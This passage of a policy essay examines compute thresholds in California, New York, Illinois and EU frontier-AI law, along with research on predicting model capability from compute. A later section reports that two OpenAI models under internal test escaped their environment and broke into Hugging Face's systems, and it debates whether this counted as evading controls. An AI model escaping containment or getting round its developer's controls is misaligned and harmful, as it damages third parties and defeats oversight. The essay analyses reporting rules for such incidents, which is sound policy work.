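Taken at face value, these answers imply that OpenAI used about a thousand times as much data as Anthropic, which is not credible. Johnston thinks Anthropic's figure is too low by four to six orders of magnitude, and points out that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The upper end of that estimate looks exaggerated, since 15 trillion is only about four orders of magnitude above one billion. Even so, neither company's answer is useful as the D in a scaling law. The EU's ranges are broad but more useful, because they have fixed limits. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for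 Claude Opus 5, released that July, uses the EU template and its token ranges.

xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing among other things that it forces companies to disclose trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), a judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case proceeds. The judge found that the company had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals. By July the case had reached a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supported greater transparency.

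### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier laws, which take effect in January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York's first version also required a model's training compute to cost more than $100 million, but the final version follows California's definition. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follows it too (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both states also copied California's seven report items and four summaries, so neither asks for compute, parameter counts or the amount of training data.

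The New York and Illinois acts make it easier to find out which companies are covered. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of those that file. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides for a similar list. The statements cover ownership and contact details, and the lists will name companies, not models.

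New York's office can also consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to add a compute field without a new law, which no California agency can do.

Illinois comes closer to checking developers' compute counts. From January 2028, large frontier developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states requires this. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To check that a developer has published a report for every frontier model, the auditor needs to know which of the developer's models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it will probably ask for the compute records. But a company that wrongly counts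 all its models as below the threshold would not expect to need an auditor, because only large frontier developers have to hire one.

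## Studies of predicting capability from training compute, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have studied how much one can infer about a model's capabilities from its training compute, usually by fitting a curve to older models and checking it against newer ones. An auditor in Illinois or an official at the AI Office could use this work if they had a reliable compute total for a model that nobody outside the company had tested. How much they could infer depends heavily on what they want to predict.

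### Compute or release date?

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models that one laboratory had trained for the purpose, which is expensive. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues proposed using existing public models instead, an approach they called observational scaling laws. They looked for the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination, the first principal component or PC-1, explained about 80% of the variation. A model that did well on one benchmark therefore usually did well on the others, so PC-1 could serve as a rough measure of general capability.

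The method can link compute to capability within a model family, a group of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the method cannot place a new family until somebody has tested models from it. They add that a line fitted to an old family will underestimate later ones because it leaves out algorithmic progress.

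Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods of forecasting benchmark scores. Three started from a model's pretraining compute and three from its release date. In each group, one method predicted the score directly, and the other two first estimated a general measure of capability, either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers and choose the better one.

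The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. Where a developer had trained a small model on far more data than the Hoffmann formula recommends, the researchers replaced its compute figure with the smallest amount of compute that could have reached the same loss.

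The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in percentage points of the benchmark score. This is the typical size of a prediction error, with large errors weighted more heavily.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate methods used no information about training. A release date reflects everything that improves with time, including algorithms, data and compute, whereas a compute figure reflects only one of these. But release date predicts capability well mainly at the frontier. In a simpler test on all the models, compute had an error of 10.2 points and release date 14.6, presumably because companies keep releasing small, weak models alongside their best ones. An official assessing one particular model would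 therefore do better with compute than with a release date, and better still with both.

The results also show that a good fit can be misleading. Straight lines from compute or date to Elo and PC-1 fitted the frontier models very well, with an R² of at least 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit). But predictions from compute through Elo were off by almost 20 points for models not used in the fit. Each group contained few frontier models, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

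Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can fix real software bugs. They based the forecasts on release date and Elo, partly because developers no longer disclosed the training compute of most frontier models. They expected agents to solve 54% of the tasks by January 2026 with a simple agent program and 87% with the best available program.

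The second forecast was about six points too high, which is less than the method's typical error in the earlier test. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the other leading scores around the turn of the year were close to that. The first forecast was much too low. The best models solved about 74% with the minimal agent program that the benchmark's maintainers run on every model. This comparison is rough because Pimpale and colleagues used a different program, which stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens.

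The likely cause, described in advance in their paper, is that the method did not account for models using more computation while they answer. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the simple agent program and 62% with the best public one. By the end of the year, the gap between the simple program and the best one was about seven points, probably because reasoning models had learned to do much of the planning and checking themselves. These results don't test training compute as a predictor, because the forecasts didn't use it.

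### The best score for a given amount of compute

Because a developer can waste compute, the best score that a given amount allows may be easier to predict than each model's score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried this with about 5,000 models that others had scored and 2,400 that they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute do not exceed, leaving out the top 2% because leaderboards contain some freak results.

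They fitted this boundary, q, as an S-shaped function of compute C:

q(C) = y₀ + L × σ(a + b log₁₀ C)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the score starts at a floor of y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L, while a and b determine where and how steeply it rises. Zhang and colleagues required b to be zero or greater, so the boundary never falls as compute grows. For a model with 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, a tenth of the EU threshold, the estimated boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions (IFEval), 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark (MATH Level 5) and 42% on graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

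To test how long such a boundary stays valid, the study divided the leaderboard models into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. If nothing had changed, 98% of the newer models would have scored below the old boundary. The actual share was within two percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and two sets of reasoning problems, BBH and MUSR. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser degree on IFEval, more newer models than expected scored above the boundary, especially in the earliest comparison.

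The team's own tests of models extended the check to March 2026. The boundaries from the old leaderboard mostly still held. Mathematics was again the main exception, and the improvement there came mainly from models with a lot of compute.

This is the best evidence so far that compute can support a useful forecast, but it is weaker than it first appears. In the main test, each comparison reached only one quarter ahead and stayed within the compute range of the models used to fit the boundary, whereas a regulator most wants to know about models beyond that range. A boundary that ignored compute also did quite well, missing the intended 98% by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve based on compute. On the study's other measure, which also penalises a boundary for lying needlessly far above the scores, using compute cut the error by about a fifth.

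A boundary predicts only the highest score a model is likely to reach. With the methods of the time, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be unlikely to score above 42% on GPQA, but it might score far lower. This could still help a regulator set a threshold, since the regulator mainly wants to avoid missing dangerous models. However, the boundary moved most on mathematics, where reasoning training has been especially effective.

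Parameter count predicts capability less well than training compute does. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, between the earliest and latest dates in their data. Part of the rise probably comes from developers training models of this size on more tokens, which a compute total would reflect. Even so, an official who knew a model's parameter count but not when its developer trained it could infer almost nothing about its mathematical ability.

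Compute predicted the performance of base models, which have not yet been post-trained, less reliably than that of post-trained models. A base model trained with more compute quite often scored lower than one trained with less, while the boundary for post-trained models rose far more consistently. Base models scored close to the post-trained boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but well below it on mathematics and instruction-following.

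When Zhang and colleagues reduced the six benchmarks to three principal components, only the first clearly rose with compute. Compute was therefore related to a model's general ability, but was little help in predicting whether it had an unusual strength, such as a particular dangerous capability.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on one scale by estimating two things together, the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark. In its basic form the method predicts a model's score as

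score = σ(s × (K − D))

where K is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and s describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. If one model took tests A and B and another took tests B and C, their results on B connect the other two tests. A program adjusts all the values of K, D and s until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The size of a point and the position of zero are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

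Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on more than 42 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)*. An ECI value means little by itself, but Epoch AI also publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark, so a reader can convert the value into expected benchmark scores. An official could convert a forecast of the index in the same way.

Researchers can use such a scale to estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute developers needed to reach the same capability in successive years. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability level that took 10^25 FLOP in one year would take about 1.7 × 10^24 the next year and 2.8 × 10^23 the year after. A model trained with that last amount would be far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk but still above its indicative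 threshold for general-purpose models.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a lower figure by a different method in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They use a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They studied two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ greatly in compute but little in training method. For most of the 30 data points, they inferred the time horizon from benchmark scores.

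The theory they were testing says that

log Y = α + γ log A + γ log C

where Y is the time horizon, A the developer's algorithmic efficiency, C the training compute, α a constant, and γ the strength of the effect. Within a family A is fixed, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. It roughly did, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for all the data explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups. This rose to 94.9% after they adjusted compute for models trained on unusually large or small amounts of data for their size.

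They estimated γ at about 0.454, so ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They also estimated algorithmic progress at roughly 3.5 times a year, and a rough calculation gives nearly the same number. Time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. With γ at 0.454, that growth requires about 14 times as much effective compute (A × C) each year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, better algorithms must have contributed the remaining factor of about 3.4.

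Over two years, an annual efficiency gain of 3.5 times compounds to about twelvefold and a gain of six times to thirty-sixfold, so an official who updates an old formula with the wrong estimate could misjudge effective compute by a factor of three. Such estimates also rely partly on outsiders' guesses about how much compute companies used, which Kaplan says have typically been too high. The estimated rate would be unaffected if the guesses were too high by the same factor every year, but if the overestimate has grown, efficiency has improved faster than these studies suggest.

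### Operations that count for more, or don't count

A yearly correction assumes that developers are gradually getting better at the same training process. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argued in a 2025 essay that the process itself was changing. (Google is subject to these rules.) When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, so the total roughly measured pretraining. Developers have since come to rely on other techniques, and the same number of operations can have very different effects.

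Reasoning training, a kind of reinforcement learning in which models practise working through hard problems, is the clearest case of capability rising with little extra training compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On MATH Level 5, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch estimates that the additional training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

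That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the training, because o1 also used more compute on each answer. Epoch also acknowledges that o1 may not have been built on GPT-4o. Its example from the Chinese company DeepSeek is cleaner because it follows one model through training. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

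Epoch's other examples concern compute that a model's total may leave out:

- DistilBERT, an early example of distillation from before the era of chatbots, kept 97% of its parent's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the parent's training compute.
- Generating synthetic data can be a large expense. For Microsoft's phi-4 it came to about a quarter of the pretraining budget, and the generator was a stronger model, GPT-4o.
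- Reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, take compute to train and run. OpenAI researchers gave much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a model of this kind.

The EU counts only some of this compute, but counting all of it wouldn't solve the problem because, as Epoch points out, nobody knows how much each activity adds to capability or how the activities interact. For example, reasoning training probably works better on a stronger base model, so one can't simply give it a fixed weight and add it to the pretraining figure.

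Epoch therefore doubts that periodically adjusting thresholds will be enough, but it still considers compute useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny.

Some of the disruption may be temporary. Epoch reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. That can't continue for long, because if reasoning training started at a tenth of pretraining, two more tenfold increases would make it ten times as large in less than a year. Once reasoning training's share of compute settles, researchers may be able to fit a new relation between compute and capability that lasts longer, provided they know the compute for each stage.

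### How long a model may work on a test

Capability is also hard to predict because test scores depend on more than the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that an agent's score varies with how many tokens it may use before the test ends. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's own narrow hacking tasks were solved only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more.

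The token limit has a larger effect on time horizons. AISI estimated that the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks about two hours long when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and on tasks about 14 hours long when given 50 million. A low limit reduces performance most on long tasks, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

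AISI found that newer models gain more from a higher token limit, so a forecaster can't correct for the limit with the same adjustment for every model. For models released over the previous year, time horizons grew about 60% faster when testers allowed 50 million tokens than when they allowed 2.5 million. A formula fitted to tests with a low limit would therefore underestimate new models by a growing margin, even with perfect information about their training.

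The pattern doesn't hold on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model stopped improving within the usual token limit, probably because an agent can't check a medical answer the way it can check a program by running it. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks. A prediction of an agent's ability has to state the token limit, and ideally should give a curve over several limits.

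### What loss adds

If two companies each use 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and one has better algorithms or cleaner data, that company's model will have a lower loss even though the compute totals are equal. A regulator with both compute and loss figures, measured in the same way for each company, could estimate how efficient each company's pretraining is.

Companies had mostly kept their models' losses secret until OpenAI published figures for 13 models on 22 November 2026. Anthropic followed with its own curve on 4 December. According to overfeed.news' summary of OpenAI's figures, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's test data, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Because loss is an average of logarithms, these figures mean that the three models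 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Much seems to depend on such small steps, and their effects are hard to predict. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's scale. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities at the next level, a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

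OpenAI plotted loss against time. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, outsiders can't tell whether the rapid improvement in 2026 came from more compute or from better use of it. This matters to a regulator with a compute threshold, because only a rise in compute would push more models above it.

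### Why the two companies' losses are not comparable

OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase, and Anthropic used different data. Some text is easier to predict than other text. A model will usually have a lower loss on computer code than on a novel, for example, because code is full of repeated names and fixed phrases.

The companies also split text into tokens differently, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000-word document. The first splits it into 1,300 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 1,040. The second splits it into 1,700 tokens and has an average loss of 0.65 per token, for a total of 1,105. The second company reports the lower average loss, but its model predicted the document less well. Dividing each total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the companies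 would still need to use the same documents.

Even OpenAI's own series may have this flaw. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company didn't correct for GPT-4o splitting text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the newer method produces fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the chart would understate the progress between the two models.

The research group METR, which published Cotra and Denain's analysis of OpenAI's data, later added Anthropic's curve. Outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves more safely than their values. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that OpenAI's loss had been almost flat before then, while Anthropic's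 had kept falling. METR estimates OpenAI's acceleration at four to ten times the earlier pace, depending on how one fits the trend.

### GPT-4o and o3

The clearest example of a capability difference that pretraining loss misses is between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about equal losses but capability scores about 20 points apart. Lorica reports scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Epoch itself lists GPT-4o at 128, and Epoch AI's table of frontier models puts o3 at 147, with a 90% interval from 145 to 149. Such scores can change between versions of the index, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announces a new statistical method in November 2026.

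Epoch finds that the best non-reasoning models gained about six points a year. At that pace, closing the gap between GPT-4o and o3 would have taken more than three years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but METR saw no matching acceleration in ECI or in its own capability index. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll. Models may differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before answering. This skill raises benchmark scores, but loss doesn't measure it. OpenAI's models could therefore have improved mainly in using tokens before 2026 and mainly in pretraining since, while their overall capability rose fairly steadily. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR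 reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

If it is right, a regulator who relied on either measure alone would have misjudged OpenAI's progress in one of the two periods. The relation might also change once a rule depended on it. Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and a capability forecast fitted before the limit would then be too low.

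### From one developer to another

Whitfill and colleagues found that extra compute had a similar benefit for Llama and Qwen models, so a single slope worked for both. The starting level differed, so each combination of model family and benchmark needed its own constant. This suggests that a slope estimated on one company's models may apply to another's, but that the constant must be estimated again.

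Suppose a developer has tested a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and found a time horizon of two hours. With γ at 0.454, a model trained the same way with three times the compute should have a time horizon of about 3.3 hours. If a rival needs six times as much compute to get the same result, its model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have a time horizon of only about an hour and a half. An official could correct for this difference by testing one of the rival's existing models under the same conditions, since one good test is enough to determine the missing constant. However, two model families are weak evidence for a common slope, and the largest models fell somewhat below the line before the adjustment for data.

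The constant holds only while the developer keeps the same methods. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, compares the best ECI scores of OpenAI and Anthropic over time. OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Applying OpenAI's new pace to Anthropic in early 2025 would have overestimated Anthropic's scores for most of that year, while extending Anthropic's own trend from before its speedup would have underestimated them in 2026.

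nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Others credit Anthropic's later acceleration to AI agents helping with its research. The data are too sparse to settle this, but for a forecaster the practical difficulty is the same: the change of pace came at a different time in each company, and a total for training compute would not have revealed it.

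| Quantity | Prediction from compute within one model family | Carrying it over to another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after pretraining | Good, if the data and methods stay the same | Needs the same test text and a correction for tokens |
| Best attainable score on knowledge tests | Fairly good | Fairly good for open models of about the same date |
| Score of one particular frontier model | Uncertain unless post-training is similar | Poor, with typical errors of 10 to 20 points in one test |
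| Mathematics and other skills that reasoning training improves | Poor when reasoning training changes | Poor |
| Time horizon of an agent | Fairly good in two families | The slope may carry over, but the level needs a test |

None of these studies fitted a relationship between training compute and results on a direct test of a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. AISI's work on hacking comes closest, but AISI varied the compute available during testing, not training.

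## Strong models below the thresholds, 2026

In the article that published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026, Kaplan also wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and in many cases "considerably less". He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

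Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder and Kaplan's co-author on the 2020 scaling paper, made the same statement on X the same day. According to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish clarified that the count includes post-training. California's definition of a frontier model also includes post-training, so a figure for pretraining alone would not have shown that the models were below the state's threshold.

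Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company can use a lot of compute on experiments to find a more efficient method, then need much less for the final training run. The European Commission's guidelines leave failed experiments out of a model's total, and California's definition mentions only the training run and later modifications. Both rules therefore miss much of the compute that makes an efficient model possible.

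### What Anthropic did not disclose

Anthropic does not appear to have published a compute figure for any individual model or explained how it counts compute. "Most" also allows for the possibility that its strongest models are above 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than that, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less.

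Nesov's revised estimate for the Opus 4 models shows how easily an outsider can be wrong. The original guess was 3 × 10^26 operations, based on about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov suggested about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. Putting both versions into the 6ND shortcut gives

C ≈ 6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13 ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 operations

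C ≈ 6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^13 ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 operations.

Neither set of assumptions looks absurd, but they put the model on opposite sides of California's threshold. Nesov also had to guess the training run's numerical precision and how efficiently Anthropic's chips run the finished model, since the parameter estimate was based partly on the company's profit margins.

The counting method could matter just as much for models near the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 1 × 10^25 to update the model during reinforcement learning, and 3 × 10^25 to generate the model's attempts at the training tasks. The total is 8 × 10^25 without the attempts and 1.1 × 10^26 with them. It is unclear from McCandlish's clarification which total Anthropic would report, or from the California law which is correct.

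Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from a larger Mythos model. If so, its training compute total would leave out most of the compute behind its abilities, which the EU's counting rules allow.

### Which laws cover these models

A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would be well above the EU threshold and below the one shared by California, New York and Illinois. In the EU, Anthropic would have to notify the Commission, report the total to two significant figures, and test the model for systemic risks. The Commission should therefore have figures for any such models that Anthropic has released in Europe since August 2025, although those figures aren't public.

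In California, Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for this model. The company is probably still a large frontier developer, because Kaplan's "most" implies that at least one of its models used 10^26 operations or more. It would still have to publish a safety framework, but the Act's duties concern its frontier models, and a model trained with less compute than the threshold is not one, however capable it is. Anthropic usually publishes a system card anyway, but the state couldn't penalise the company if it stopped doing so for models below the threshold.

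The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that more models could cross the threshold over time and bring in developers the legislature had not meant to cover. The number of ordinary models above 10^26 operations may still grow while some of the best ones stay below it, as Hooker predicted for fixed thresholds in 2024.

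Strong models are less likely to fall below the EU threshold for now, but this will not last long if efficiency keeps improving at the estimated rates. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 after about 15 months. At 3.5-fold a year, the same reduction would take about 22 months.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI disclosed the incident. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), California's law did not require this disclosure and did not apply to similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards.

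McCandlish blamed the compute threshold, citing a California review as having found that it kept such incidents out of the law's scope. That can be only part of the explanation, because the Act requires a report only if an incident meets two conditions. It must involve a model above the compute threshold, and it must be a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA defines such an incident as any of the following:

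- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury; or
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

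Nobody appears to have been hurt in the July incident, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. That rules out the first three categories. The fourth is arguable because the models got around OpenAI's controls, but a regulator would also have to find that they had deceived OpenAI and that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

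State officials disagreed, saying the incident didn't meet the Act's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. "Reporting threshold" more naturally describes how serious an incident has to be, though it could refer to compute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, similarly explains that companies generally have to report when unauthorised access or loss of control leads to injury or damage. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

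The definition of a critical safety incident was probably enough to exclude the OpenAI case. It is unclear whether the compute threshold would also have excluded it, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the training compute of the two models. OpenAI's August request to amend the law concerned the definition and the stage of development, which is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't see the compute threshold as the obstacle.

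If a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations caused a death, the Act would not require the developer to report it, because the model is below the compute threshold. McCandlish is right that the threshold leaves incidents out of scope, but lowering it would not by itself have made OpenAI report the July incident.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, unlike under California's law. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The EU has both a lower compute threshold and a different test for serious incidents, so comparing the two laws can't show which of California's two conditions matters more.

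### California's two reviews

It is not certain which review McCandlish meant, because California had two under way in 2026.

The California Department of Technology's yearly review of the Act's definitions was due on 1 January 2027. The state's register of agency reports listed no filing as of August. The department accepted comments only until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The comment deadline came before the July incidents and six months before Anthropic's statement about its models' compute.

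On the comment form, the department also told people not to include confidential or proprietary information, and warned that it might publish their answers under their names. A company therefore could not use the form to tell the state privately how much compute it had used to train its models. The department may have other sources, but anyone reviewing a compute threshold would want to know which leading models fall below it.

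McCandlish was more likely referring to a report that the state's Government Operations Agency published in November, which resulted from an order Governor Newsom issued in September. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch". The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University.

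Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations:

- The state should set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models, which the state could order in an emergency.
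- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of these recommendations mentions a compute figure, but together they address both reasons an incident can fall outside the current law. Wider reporting would deal with the definition of an incident, and standards for all companies would make the compute threshold less important. Much depends on the details, since a baseline for every developer presumably has to be much lighter than one written for a few rich companies.

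The compute threshold's role in the Act was deliberate. Amendments in 2025 excluded foundation models below the threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024, told Pho that adopting the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 1047 defined safety incidents more broadly, but it also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Returning to SB 1047 would have helped with incidents like OpenAI's, but not with strong models below the compute threshold.

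On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November report. He also said that an executive order the following week would let agencies start preparing for the bills (KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026)).

### Proposals to change who is covered

Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. This would cover a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and match California's threshold to the EU's. Anthropic already has to track this threshold for its European releases, so the change would add little work for the company. The two jurisdictions could still get different totals for the same model unless California also adopted rules for counting operations.

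Lowering the threshold would help only temporarily. By the efficiency estimates above, the compute needed for frontier capabilities that now take 10^26 operations could fall below the new threshold within two years, so the legislature would have to keep lowering it.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked for the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to Constantin, OpenAI would count an incident as serious if a model's behaviour might defeat another organisation's security and expose its private data. This definition closely fits the July incident, but it would not cover a model that got around only its own developer's security.

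The request also keeps the term "frontier model". A model halfway through a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations arguably isn't a frontier model yet. An amendment would have to settle this, perhaps by counting the compute the developer intends to use, as the Act already does when it defines a frontier developer.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports another expert's concern that tougher rules could protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller rivals would struggle with the cost. OpenAI reported that its new safeguards required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. These burdens are a reason to be careful about which companies the rules cover. But they are a weak argument against requiring a company to report that its model has broken into someone else's computers, since writing such a report costs far less than securing a training cluster.

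*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, focuses more on making the present approach work than on replacing it. Its summary treats which companies to cover as one of California's main design choices, and calls for stronger independent evaluation and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. One contributor has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

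A trigger based on capability would most directly address efficient models. California's expert group on frontier AI considered this in June 2025, before the legislature passed SB 53. Law firms emphasised different parts of its conclusions. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) quotes its finding that training compute may be the "most attractive option" for a threshold. Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* stresses its warning that static thresholds can miss risky small models and burden harmless large ones. On that firm's reading, a small model that helps design malware should be scrutinised, while a larger one used only to analyse business data might not need to be.

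These positions are easy to reconcile if rules use compute as a first filter and then add models it missed based on their capabilities. The EU's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP works roughly this way. But someone has to test a model to discover that it qualifies, and a company has an incentive not to test thoroughly. A capability trigger therefore needs either mandatory tests for models below the compute threshold or testers from outside the company.

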